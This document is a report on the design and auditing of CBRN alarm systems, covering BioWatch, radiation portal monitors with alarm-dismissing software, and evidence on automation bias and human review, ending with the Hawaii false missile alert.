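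The chance that BioWatch would detect a real attack, s, is unknown. Twelve years without an attack provide plenty of evidence about false alarms but almost none about how often the system would miss an attack. DHS can't release a live agent in a city to test it, so it has relied on test chambers, substitute organisms and computer models. GAO concluded that DHS had no reliable basis for saying what kinds and sizes of attack the system could detect.

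### The laboratory in a box

DHS wanted a faster system from the start. Its planned replacement, Generation 3 (Gen-3), was a single device that would collect air, analyze it every four to six hours and send the result to officials over a network. Nobody would have had to fetch a filter, drive it to a laboratory or prepare the sample. The device would also have replaced the laboratory director's review of a test before anyone is notified, but not the calls or the local decision.

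Health officials objected mainly to losing that review. Smole argued that a laboratory director cannot judge the quality of a result from a red or green light alone, and would also need the readings, the control sample results, the settings and the known weaknesses of the device. Umair Shah, the head of public health in the county around Houston, compared acting on an automatic alarm to sending a patient for major surgery because of one spot on a mammogram. Shah also pointed out that more tests would bring more false alarms. Gen-3 devices were to run four to six tests a day, while BioWatch generally ran one.

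DHS tested two candidate devices in 2010 and 2011, and one dropped out after failing to meet a requirement. DHS had set a maximum false-positive rate of one in ten million but did not specify the unit, such as per test or per day. It then ran 15 to 20 tests per agent. Even 20 runs without a false alarm would not rule out a false-positive rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million runs without a false alarm, or about 23 years for a network of 600 devices each running six tests a day.

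DHS officials replied, correctly, that nobody could verify such a rate by experiment. GAO answered that DHS should then choose a different measure or drop the requirement. Another option is to confirm each alarm with a second, independent test. If each test had a false-positive rate of one in 3,200, both would give a false positive about once in ten million times, and about 10,000 runs of each without a false positive could demonstrate the separate rates. The hard part would be showing that the tests are independent.

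The trials were also a weak test of whether dirt in the air would interfere with the analysis. The testers used washings from BioWatch filters, but DHS had pooled filters from different places without telling them which places, so any one pollutant was heavily diluted. In the final field trial, in Chicago, devices on underground platforms broke down more often than those elsewhere, possibly because of metal dust from train brakes. DHS also did not determine how well the network would perform or involve local health officials in setting the requirements.

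DHS cancelled Gen-3 in April 2014. Testing had gone badly, and DHS read a study of the alternatives as showing that the benefits of automation did not justify the cost of a full switch. By GAO's figures, an automatic system would cost about $96 million a year, not counting the purchase of the devices, compared with $85 million for BioWatch with one test a day.

Faster detection might also have saved fewer lives than its supporters expected. GAO cites an anthrax model in which detecting an attack after two days and taking ten more to distribute medication led to more deaths than detecting it after five days and distributing medication in two. In another model, of a disease that takes more than a week to produce symptoms, detection in four hours rather than 36 made little difference. The case for speed was stronger in transport hubs, where exposed people soon scatter and officials can no longer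 find them.

### BD21 and BioWatch in 2026

DHS began its next attempt, Biodetection for the 21st Century (BD21), in 2018 and intended it to replace the BioWatch collectors by 2025. Sensors on site would monitor the air continuously, and an algorithm would raise an alarm when biological material rose above its normal level. PCR would then identify the material. The alarm would be fast but could not identify an organism, so telling an attack from a harmless change would depend almost entirely on PCR.

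The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Saving Sisyphus* (2021) reported that the finished algorithm would probably allow one false alarm per day at each location. DHS compared this with collecting a filter every day. The commission, a group of former senior politicians and officials who want BioWatch replaced, answered that responding to an alarm takes far more people and money than changing a filter, and that cities might refuse to respond.

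Whether one false alarm a day is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. It may be tolerable if the alarm only starts an automatic PCR test, but it clearly isn't if the alarm sends out a response team. Over twenty years, each location would have 7,300 false alarms, so staff would have good reason to ignore them.

The commission preferred the system the Pentagon has used in its own building since 2004. Inexpensive particle counters run continuously and trigger a second device when something unusual appears in the air. The second device contains engineered cells that glow on contact with certain organisms, and it can detect small amounts within five minutes. A laboratory in the building then runs confirmatory tests. Each stage works on a different principle, and samples don't have to be transported across a city. The commission calls this system effective but gives no error rates for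 it. It is also much easier to operate such a system in a single guarded building with its own laboratory than across 30 metropolitan areas.

BD21 made slow progress. DHS had started it without consulting local officials and industry, and paused it in October 2019 to do so. The pandemic then delayed it further, and in September 2021 DHS was still asking companies what sensors they could offer. The first devices would have worked only indoors, so the old collectors would have stayed in place outside.

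The 2025 target passed and the daily filter has not been replaced, so the confirmation chain in use in 2026 is essentially the one GAO examined in 2015. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, published in April 2026, describes collectors that draw air through filters for 24 hours and operators who deliver the filters to a laboratory for PCR. It funded field work only until the end of July. In mid-July, FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offered $35 million for the next round, including daily transport of filters. BioWatch runs in more than 30 metropolitan areas across 22 states and, according to FEMA, protects about a third of the US population.

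### Two faster designs

Chemical detection in subways can be much faster because many toxic gases affect people within minutes. In the PROTECT system, the operator checks an alarm on the station's cameras, which can take less than a minute. The whole response took five minutes in an early exercise with smoke.

The camera is useful because it does not rely on chemistry, and a cleaning fluid that sets off the detector does not make passengers collapse. Suppose that at the railway station, which has 240 false alarms for every real one, several people visibly collapse in 90 per cent of real releases and in one in a thousand false alarms. Seeing them collapse multiplies the odds of a real release by 900, which raises its probability from 0.4 to 79 per cent. With the invented costs used earlier, that is high enough to justify evacuating the district.

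A calm picture is weaker evidence because the platform may be empty late at night, and some toxic chemicals take hours to cause symptoms. An operator who sees nothing wrong should therefore keep other checks going. Because the operator knows the detector has sounded, automation bias may also affect how they read an ambiguous picture.

The US Postal Service's Biohazard Detection System tests the air around mail-sorting equipment for anthrax. Of the systems in service, it is the closest to a self-contained automated laboratory. It collects air for about an hour, then runs an automatic PCR test that takes roughly half an hour. A positive result sets off the site's emergency plan, under which staff stop the machines, shut down the ventilation and leave the building without waiting for a laboratory to confirm the result.

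Laboratory confirmation comes afterwards. Smole says a positive result counts as confirmed only when a public health laboratory has retested the machine's cartridge with the laboratory's own reagents. Transport and testing take hours; for comparison, BioWatch allows up to 12 hours for both.

| System | What the machine triggers | What people check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioWatch | Nothing; the collector only gathers material | Laboratory data, then weather, illness and intelligence | 12–36 hours to a result, then a call within two hours |
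| Subway chemical detection | An alarm, and cameras that turn to the spot | Whether people are ill or there is a harmless cause | Minutes |
| Postal anthrax detection | An alarm that starts the site's emergency plan | A laboratory retest of the same sample | About 90 minutes to the alarm, then hours for the retest |

The postal design works because the two decisions need different amounts of certainty. Emptying one building for a few hours does little harm, whereas giving antibiotics to a whole workforce has side effects and uses up stocks. The National Academies' *Performance Standards Provide Confidence in Results* describes a similar division in American standards for detection tests. First responders can use one class of test to support the evacuation of a building, while a second class, done in a laboratory, supports medical measures such as handing out antibiotics.

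BioWatch can't simply copy either system. A camera would show nothing unusual after a biological release, because people don't fall ill until days later. The postal machine tests for one agent in one kind of building with a known workforce, while BioWatch tests for several in the open air of whole cities.

### What a second check has to add

A check is worth waiting for if it would come out differently in a false alarm. Designers therefore have to start from the likely causes of false alarms and ask which of them each check would expose. For a biological alarm, the answers look roughly like this:

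| Second check | What it can expose | What can still fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Same test, same sample | A one-off error in handling or measurement | Contamination of the sample, harmless relatives |
| Other DNA segments, same sample | A chance match on one segment | Close relatives, organisms that occur naturally |
| A second collector | A fault or contamination at one site | An organism common across the region |
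| Growing the organism | Dead material | Living organisms that occur naturally |
| Sick people or animals | Most harmless causes | A natural outbreak |

BioWatch's verification step belongs in the second row, which explains how so many results could pass both PCR tests without an attack. The postal retest is similar because it is another PCR test on the same material, though it guards well against a faulty machine. In BioWatch, independent evidence comes only on the conference call, when somebody reports what hospitals, vets and investigators have seen.

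Health officials around San Francisco have put this reasoning into a table that guides their decisions, according to the National Academies workshop. The table ranks a weak signal from one collector as an unlikely release if the organism lives in the region. The ranking can rise to "probable" if other collectors are positive, swabs from nearby surfaces contain the organism, people or animals are ill, or there is a credible threat. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside the original sample. For the same reason, researchers at Argonne have looked for collector layouts that make a real release less likely to reach only one collector.

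Requiring confirmation also means that officials miss more real releases. If they act only when two independent tests are positive, and each test detects 95 per cent of real releases, they will act on about 90 per cent of them. The second test doubles the share missed, from 5 to about 10 per cent. Missed releases also increase when software clears alarms before anyone sees them. The postal system limits the harm by evacuating on the first result and waiting for the second only to decide on medication, so staff have already left the building if the laboratory wrongly clears a real release.

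## How to audit alarms that software dismisses

Managers learn a lot about needless alarms from complaints and incident reports but almost nothing about missed threats, so somebody has to look for the misses deliberately. After a false alarm, an officer searches the truck, finds a load of tiles and can report the mistake. When software wrongly dismisses an alarm, the truck drives on and nobody has a reason to look at the decision again. There may be no record of the alarm unless the system stores the ones it dismisses.

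### Radiation alarms at the border

A radiation portal monitor has sensor panels on both sides of a traffic lane and raises an alarm when a passing vehicle gives off more radiation than a set level. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had 1,250 of these systems in October 2020, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal Monitor Systems* (2022).

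Most radiation alarms have a harmless cause, because many ordinary goods are slightly radioactive. Granite and tile can contain natural uranium and thorium. Fertiliser, cat litter and bananas also give off radiation, which adds up in a full truckload. American officials call alarms from such goods nuisance alarms.

According to GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), officers resolve an alarm by sending the vehicle to a secondary inspection area, sometimes through a second portal monitor to confirm the reading, and using a handheld detector to identify the source. CBP's rules require them to do this for every confirmed alarm and to assess whether the material is a threat. More than 20 million cargo containers and 100 million vehicles pass through US ports of entry each year, and by GAO's 2016 count they caused hundreds of thousands of false alarms. Geelhood, Ely and colleagues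 write in *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings* that the first scan needs a high probability of detection but must not overwhelm secondary inspection.

CBP first reduced the number of alarms by changing fixed rules. The monitors had all used the same settings, which relied mainly on the total amount of radiation. From 2014, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) adjusted each monitor to its usual cargo and gave more weight to the energy of the radiation, which helps to tell one material from another. PNNL's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) reports that alarms fell by an average of 78 per cent at seaports and 44 per cent at land crossings. There were 230,000 fewer alarms a year, which saved 57,000 hours of work, or about 15 minutes for each alarm avoided. PNNL also says that detection of threats improved, but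 its announcement gives no figures for this.

### How ERNIE sorts alarms

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, went further by using a learned component. *Contextually Aware Nuclear Evaluation System* (Labov, Pivovaroff and colleagues, 2007) had already described software that learned from sample incidents and the expertise of nuclear analysts. Some of the same researchers then developed ERNIE (Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation) with Carnegie Mellon University, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and others.

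ERNIE takes the portal monitor's measurements, calculates features that help distinguish kinds of sources, and passes them to a trained model. The model's prediction leads to a recommended action. *User Interface Design and Development* (Dueno Ortiz, Jacomb-Hood and colleagues, 2013) describes ERNIE as decision support for customs officers. In the paper's demonstration version, the program processed scans until it found a threat, then displayed the information the officer needed. The officer therefore had nothing on the screen to question when the software let a truck through.

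CBP officials told GAO that the software had cut false alarms tenfold at one seaport. By early 2022 CBP had added it to at least 60 seaport monitors, about one in twenty of all its monitors, and intended to extend it to land borders. At a port with 100 false alarms a day, a tenfold cut would leave 10, and officers would no longer see the other 90. The tenfold cut is good evidence that the software saves work, but it can't show whether any of those 90 alarms was a real threat.

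New hardware has done less well. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) describes a plan to buy monitors with up to 99 per cent fewer false alarms, which would have let officers supervise lanes remotely and do other work between alarms. CBP officials said that in later tests the new monitors had more false alarms than the old ones. The planned completion date slipped from 2020 to 2024. In April 2026 the department was still requesting $21 million for a limited number of monitors, according to the trade consultancy CT Strategies.

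### Explosives in baggage

Airports use comparable software to look for explosives. A scanner builds a three-dimensional X-ray image of each checked bag, and software estimates the material properties of each item and compares them with criteria set by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). According to the National Academies, the result is always a trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. A bag that meets none of the criteria normally goes onto the aircraft without anyone looking at its image.

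At the passenger checkpoint, TSA officers have traditionally inspected the images themselves. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) describes neural networks that find and mark threats in those images. If the software overlooks an item, the officer may still see it. Sabatino (2026) told Congress that CBP officers in remote command centres likewise review images from drive-through vehicle scanners in real time and flag vehicles for secondary inspection. If an airport or port instead showed officers only the images that the software had flagged, the same program would need a different kind of audit, even if its accuracy were unchanged, because no person would catch the threats it missed.

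Early research on cabin bags reported high accuracy, but it covered only selected prohibited items. The TSA keeps the detection rates of its working scanners secret, so outsiders can't tell how close the research results are to daily performance. Independent auditors with security clearance therefore matter more here than for a system with public test results.

### What a clean random sample proves

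The obvious way to audit dismissed alarms is to fully examine a random sample of n of them. Let m be the miss rate, the share of dismissed alarms that concealed a real threat. Each sampled alarm is harmless with probability 1 − m, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − m)^n.

Suppose the auditors find no miss. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of m at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

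(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is almost exactly −m. So nm is about 3, and:

m ≈ 3/n

If 300 reviews find no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and 3,000 such reviews lower that upper bound to 0.1 per cent. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of reviews.

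The table applies the formula to a system that dismisses 200,000 alarms a year, a hypothetical figure that is roughly realistic for a national fleet.

| Reviews, no miss found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses still possible in the year | Chance of finding a single miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 200 | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 20 | 15% |

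The last column shows that if one dismissed truck in the year carried smuggled nuclear material, 3,000 reviews would almost certainly not include it. Auditors would have to examine 190,000 of the 200,000 trucks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

The bound also applies only to the share of dismissals that were wrong, whereas a security official wants to know what share of real threats the software dismisses. In a year without smuggling, a program that dismissed every alarm would pass an audit of any size, although it would miss every real threat. A random sample of ordinary trade contains tiles, fertiliser and other harmless goods, but no nuclear material. A clean result therefore shows that the software handles harmless goods correctly, but gives no information about how it would treat nuclear material.

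Sampling also cannot provide as much certainty as the consequences of a missed threat require. If letting a nuclear device through is ten million times as bad as a needless 15-minute inspection, software should dismiss an alarm only when the probability of a threat is below about one in ten million. As with the Gen-3 biological detector, showing this would take about 30 million sampled dismissals with no threats found.

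Sampling is still worth doing because it takes little time and finds common errors. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take about 750 hours a year, just over 1 per cent of the time that PNNL's new settings saved. Reviewers could find that the software had started to dismiss medical or industrial sources that officers are supposed to identify, or that an update had gone wrong at one port.

Whether the formula applies depends on how the alarms are sampled. Auditors have to pick alarms at random while the truck is still there, because stored data can't show what was in a container that has left. The system can do this by referring a small random share of dismissed alarms to secondary inspection. The officer shouldn't know which referrals are random, since an officer who expects to find nothing will look less carefully. Rerunning the same software on the data would only repeat its mistakes.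 If the auditors want a bound of 0.1 per cent for each of ten kinds of cargo, they need 3,000 reviews for each kind, or 30,000 in all.

None of this covers vehicles that never set off an alarm. PNNL's new settings removed 230,000 alarms a year, so the vehicles that would have set them off no longer appear in any sample of dismissed alarms. A second, smaller sample should therefore come from traffic that passed without an alarm.

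### Test items inserted under supervision

Because the sample contains no real threats, auditors have to add substitutes. At a port, authorised staff send a safe, licensed radioactive source through the lane with ordinary cargo and check whether the system refers it to an officer. Auditors can then use the 3/n formula to give officials the figure they want. If the software dismisses none of 300 test items, it probably dismisses fewer than 1 per cent of items like those.

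Testing each of 60 monitors once a week would give 3,120 tests a year. If all succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.1 per cent for the group but nearly 6 per cent for any single monitor, which would have only 52 tests. Pooling the results makes sense only if the monitors behave alike, and the inspector general's audit gives reason to doubt that they do.

DHS OIG found that CBP measured how often its monitors were available, which does not show whether they can detect a threat. The monitors could not alert officers to failures in real time. CBP's own rules required operational checks with radioactive material, but some ports had left them out of their local procedures. In January 2021 CBP told its field offices to add these checks. CBP had not reassessed its ageing panels since 2018, and declined an offer from its partner office in the department to do the analysis.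 The department accepted both recommendations but complained that the report ignored the programme's achievements.

A worn-out panel and a harmless truck look the same to an officer in the lane, since neither causes an alarm. A physical test item checks the panel, the software and the officer's response together. Testers can also add a simulated signal to the recorded data. This is cheaper and lets them try materials that nobody would drive through a port, but it would not reveal a faulty panel. Simulations can also be wrong. CBP officials told GAO that errors in the complex software for testing certain threats had helped delay the new monitors.

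Airports have long tested screeners with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. If software clears bags before anyone sees them, this method does not test those decisions, so testers need real bags containing harmless imitation explosives.

The choice of test items matters as much as their number. Fotion (2016), in *Optimizing the Performance of Radionuclide Identification Software in the Hunt for Nuclear Security Threats*, tested a related Livermore program on 82 radioactive materials, with about 100 samples of most of them. Fotion weighted part of the score by how often customs analysts encountered each material, so that errors on extremely rare ones counted less. This is a reasonable way to measure everyday usefulness, but for software that clears alarms, such an average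 could hide a failure on the few materials that matter most. Auditors should therefore ask for a separate result for each class of threat.

Each test needs someone who authorises it, confirms that the item has left the lane, and marks the event as a test in the records. Unmarked tests may end up in the alarm statistics or in the training data for the next version of the software. The developers shouldn't know the full set of items in advance, because they could tune the software to pass.

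### Running old and new software side by side

The best time to check dismissals is before the software is allowed to dismiss alarms. In parallel running, the old system still determines which trucks officers inspect, while the new one records what it would have done. Fotion reports that in 2016 ERNIE was silently collecting data at the port of Tacoma in Washington State. The stated purpose was to improve the software, but the same arrangement can serve as a trial.

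Suppose officers resolve 10,000 alarms during the trial and the new software would have dismissed 9,000 of them. The officers have already inspected all 9,000, at no extra cost. If none was a threat, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.03 per cent, far lower than most later audits could achieve. Officers mustn't see the new software's verdict during the trial, because it may influence their own. Auditors should also look at the trucks that only the new software would have stopped, since some may carry threats that the old system misses.

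This supply of checked answers ends when the new software takes over. Officers then inspect only what it refers to them, so evidence about its misses becomes scarce just as those misses start to matter. This is a strong reason to run a long trial that includes test items, and to continue random referrals afterwards.

### Who sets the clearing threshold

Somebody has to decide how suspicious a truck must look before an officer inspects it. PNNL calculated the likely results of several options for each monitor's revised settings, and CBP chose one. This is a sound division of work, with analysts estimating what each setting would do and an accountable official accepting the consequences.

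The official needs to see the effects of both false alarms and missed threats, but false alarms are much easier to see. Each one takes staff time and holds up a truck, whereas a missed threat may never be discovered. *Process for Conducting a Cost Benefit Analysis for New Radiation Portal Monitors*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, notes that CBP may be able to reduce staffing where false alarms fall far enough. A manager who is judged on queues and overtime will tend to favour dismissing more alarms.

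For example, in the dispute over the new monitors, CBP officials told GAO that the specifications covered threats they considered improbable, and that this had probably raised the number of false alarms. They expected an extra 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning per monitor each day, which they considered unacceptable. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which was buying the monitors, denied that the requirements had caused the delays and pointed out that CBP had approved them in 2020. According to CBP, the approved requirements allowed nearly twice the false alarm rate of the existing fleet.

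This argument is about which threats the country is willing to risk missing, so more test data wouldn't settle it. Both offices hoped that machine learning could reduce false alarms once the new monitors were in place. If the software does this by dismissing signals that resemble the "improbable" threats, the system will no longer meet a requirement that the two offices formally agreed on. Any retraining that changes which alarms the software dismisses should therefore need the same approval as a new threshold, and the approval should state which threats become harder to detect.

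In 2022, CBP still had to argue its case with another office. The 2026 budget request would move the portal monitor programme from CWMD to CBP, according to CT Strategies, and seeks money for AI to speed up the screening of cargo containers. CBP saves staff time when software dismisses an alarm, and under this plan it would also run the programme that determines which alarms are dismissed. If this happens, an office outside CBP should choose the test items, receive the audit results directly and have the power to restore the old threshold.

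## How well people check machine recommendations

When software recommends an evacuation or refers an alarm to an operator, plans usually rely on the operator to notice if the software is wrong. How much this check helps depends on how many of the software's errors the operator catches and how often they reject correct advice. An operator who catches few errors and rejects a lot of correct advice makes the system less accurate than the software alone.

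The standard definition of automation bias, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the station operator orders an evacuation because the system reports a toxic chemical, although the camera shows a cleaner with a spilled bottle. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. Passengers may be coughing, for instance, but the operator does nothing because the detector has not raised an alarm.

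People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct machine recommendations. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, recall that in 1988 the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the airliner down.

### Experiments in control rooms

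In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) put 47 people in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half had an AI system that detected faults and recommended procedures and control settings. This group reacted faster, followed the operating instructions more accurately and reported a lower workload. But the plant recovered about equally well in both groups, and the group without the AI had a higher combined performance score.

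The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what the plant was doing. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the AI's suggestion more than at the written procedure. When many alarms went off at once, they found it hard to follow the recommendations precisely and return the plant to normal.

The nuclear evidence is more favourable. Abbas and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 32 graduate students, with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, used software to choose the right procedure for an abnormal event. The software cut both their errors and decision time by 25 per cent.

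Neither result shows how well operators catch bad advice, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as optimal and the nuclear figures measure how much a working tool helps. A plant manager could reasonably use those figures to justify buying such a tool, but not relying on operators to catch its errors.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The clearest experiments with deliberate software errors come from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients. Correct software warnings reduced the number of prescribing errors they missed by 38 to 47 per cent, depending on the difficulty of the task. When the software failed to warn of an error, they missed 25 to 33 per cent more than they did without software. They also accepted more than half of its false warnings.

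Wrong machine recommendations mislead experienced people too, though less than inexperienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. A real product would probably be wrong less often, but rarer errors would be even harder to notice.

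Some evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public on a target identification task. Each person made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, but military training may not be the reason, since participants were not randomly assigned to it.

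Motivated experts are probably better reviewers than online workers, but the wrong suggestions still badly misled the radiologists, who were experts reading mammograms. CBRNe operators are worse off than radiologists in one respect, because they may never have seen a real case.

### Does a person plus a machine beat either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

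The same researchers' 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it drew on 106 experiments and found losses in decision tasks but gains in creating content. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI alone.

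These are averages over very different tasks, and they count speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers made only small checks. The two analyses cannot predict how an operator will perform in a particular station. However, they show that comparing an operator with AI to an operator without AI is too easy a test, because it cannot reveal whether the operator is making the AI's output worse. A trial needs a third arm in which the machine's recommendations are used without review.

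Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The finding is exploratory, but it fits the division of work in PROTECT, the subway detection system in which the detector samples the air and the operator looks at the passengers.

### A worked example of joint performance

In this invented example, a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewer A checks each recommendation against separate evidence, such as a camera. A catches 80 per cent of the machine's errors, so 100 of the 500 remain. A also rejects 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which adds 190 errors. The total after review is 290 errors, compared with 500 for the machine alone.

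Reviewer B looks only at the data the machine used. Half of the machine's errors have a cause that also misleads B, such as a solvent that resembles a toxic chemical on the screen. B catches only 10 per cent of these errors and 80 per cent of the others, which is 225 of the 500, or 45 per cent. B misses the other 275 and makes the same 190 wrong rejections, so B and the machine together make 465 errors, only slightly fewer than the machine alone.

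| Situation | Machine alone | With reviewer A | With reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, 5% of advice wrong | 500 | 290 | 465 |
| Time pressure, 5% of advice wrong | 500 | 535 | 635 |
| Enough time, 0.5% of advice wrong | 50 | 209 | about 227 |

In the second row, haste lowers the 80 per cent catch rate to 50 per cent and raises wrong rejections from 2 to 3 per cent, so both reviewers do more harm than good. In the third row, the machine makes a tenth as many errors and the reviewers perform as well as in the first row. Reviewer A lets 10 of the 50 errors through but rejects 199 correct recommendations.

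The third row overstates how well reviewers do, because people get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that detection declines as signals become rarer and people monitor for longer. Reviewers also tend to be less attentive when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

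The break-even point follows from a short calculation. Let m be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Review reduces the number of errors when mc is greater than (1 − m)w, which rearranges to:

m > w / (c + w)

Reviewer A is useful if the machine is wrong more than 2.4 per cent of the time, and reviewer B if it is wrong more than 4.3 per cent. Real people can do much worse. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants rejected a steering aid's advice in 43 per cent of cases when it was wrong and 25 per cent when it was right. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the aid is wrong more than about a third of the time.

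A count of errors gives them all equal weight. In the third row, reviewer A removes 40 errors and adds 199, which is still worthwhile if each error removed does more than about five times as much harm as each error added. That may be true if A prevents needless evacuations and causes only short delays, but it is not true if A's errors include rejecting warnings of real releases. Designers can limit this harm by letting a person start a protective action but not easily cancel one, as in a reactor protection system.

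The gap between the two reviewers comes from correlation between human and machine errors, for which there is good evidence. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed cases in which one person had correctly disagreed with a wrong AI. A second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, reached the right answer only 47 per cent of the time. Some cases are hard for everyone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even an imperfect AI adviser can improve safety if its errors are unrelated to human lapses, and that correlated errors are the most dangerous. Evaluators should therefore measure c on the machine's actual errors, because a reviewer's score on ordinary cases is a poor guide to it.

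### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, the state of Hawaii warned residents and visitors of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The employee who sent the warning had either misunderstood a drill or selected the wrong menu item, and had not received wrong advice from a machine. Nobody else had to approve the warning before it went out.

Oliveira (2018) reconstructed the events for the state in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*. Staff at the warning point, a control room staffed around the clock, had practised the missile checklist 26 times. That morning's drill took place during a shift change. At 8:06 the outgoing supervisor phoned the room from outside, posing as the US Pacific Command, which would report a real launch, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise" repeated three times, but it also included the sentence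 "This is not a drill".

*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony by an official of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), reports that the incoming supervisor had heard about the drill only minutes earlier and thought it was for the outgoing shift, so the drill ran without supervision. Staff pretended to sound the sirens but used the real alert software, where one drop-down menu listed both "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert". An employee selected "Missile alert" and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

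The employee later said that they had heard "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believed the attack was real. Maui Now reported that the FCC could not interview the employee, so it could not judge whether this was true or whether they had picked the wrong item by accident. A confirmation question such as "Send a real missile alert to the public?" might stop someone who had picked the wrong item, but someone who believed a missile was coming would still click "yes".

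A second approver would probably have helped in both cases. McGinnis testified that only this employee thought the threat was real, so requiring a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert. But the software could not require a second person's credentials, and only some shifts required two people, according to a second state review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018).

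The agency knew about its mistake almost at once but took 38 minutes to correct it through the warning system.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Phones receive the alert; a caller to the warning point learns that it is false |
| 8:09 | Staff tell the county authorities that there is no missile |
| 8:10 | The head of the state's military department confirms with Pacific Command that there was no launch |
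| 8:13 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops further transmission but sends no correction |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter |
| 8:30 | An official reaches FEMA for advice |
| 8:32 | The official logs in remotely and drafts a correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio |

The checklist had 20 steps, but none covered a false alert. Staff had no correction ready and had to create an event code for one. They also mistakenly believed they had to consult FEMA first. The agency's planners had already seen the need for an "all clear" message, and Oliveira concluded that preparing the message during the previous two months would have prevented the delay. Meanwhile, calls from the public overloaded the agency's phone lines, and its website crashed within minutes.

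On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) suspended missile drills, began requiring two people for tests and real alerts, and installed a command to cancel alerts quickly. An "all clear" option followed on 24 January. Later changes included supervised drills and templates for corrections, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018).

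The technical safeguards took longer than the rules. In mid-February, Hara rated the software's two-person check as half finished, and work had not begun on a separate computer for drills. Until the software enforces a two-person rule, it depends on staff following it. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency later told the state legislature that it had shelved the missile warning programme, so the case is better evidence of what went wrong than of how well the new procedure works.

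### Which remedies work

Reviewers are less likely to accept wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Berger and colleagues tested a stricter version of this approach on ten existing datasets, including ones for diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. This method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

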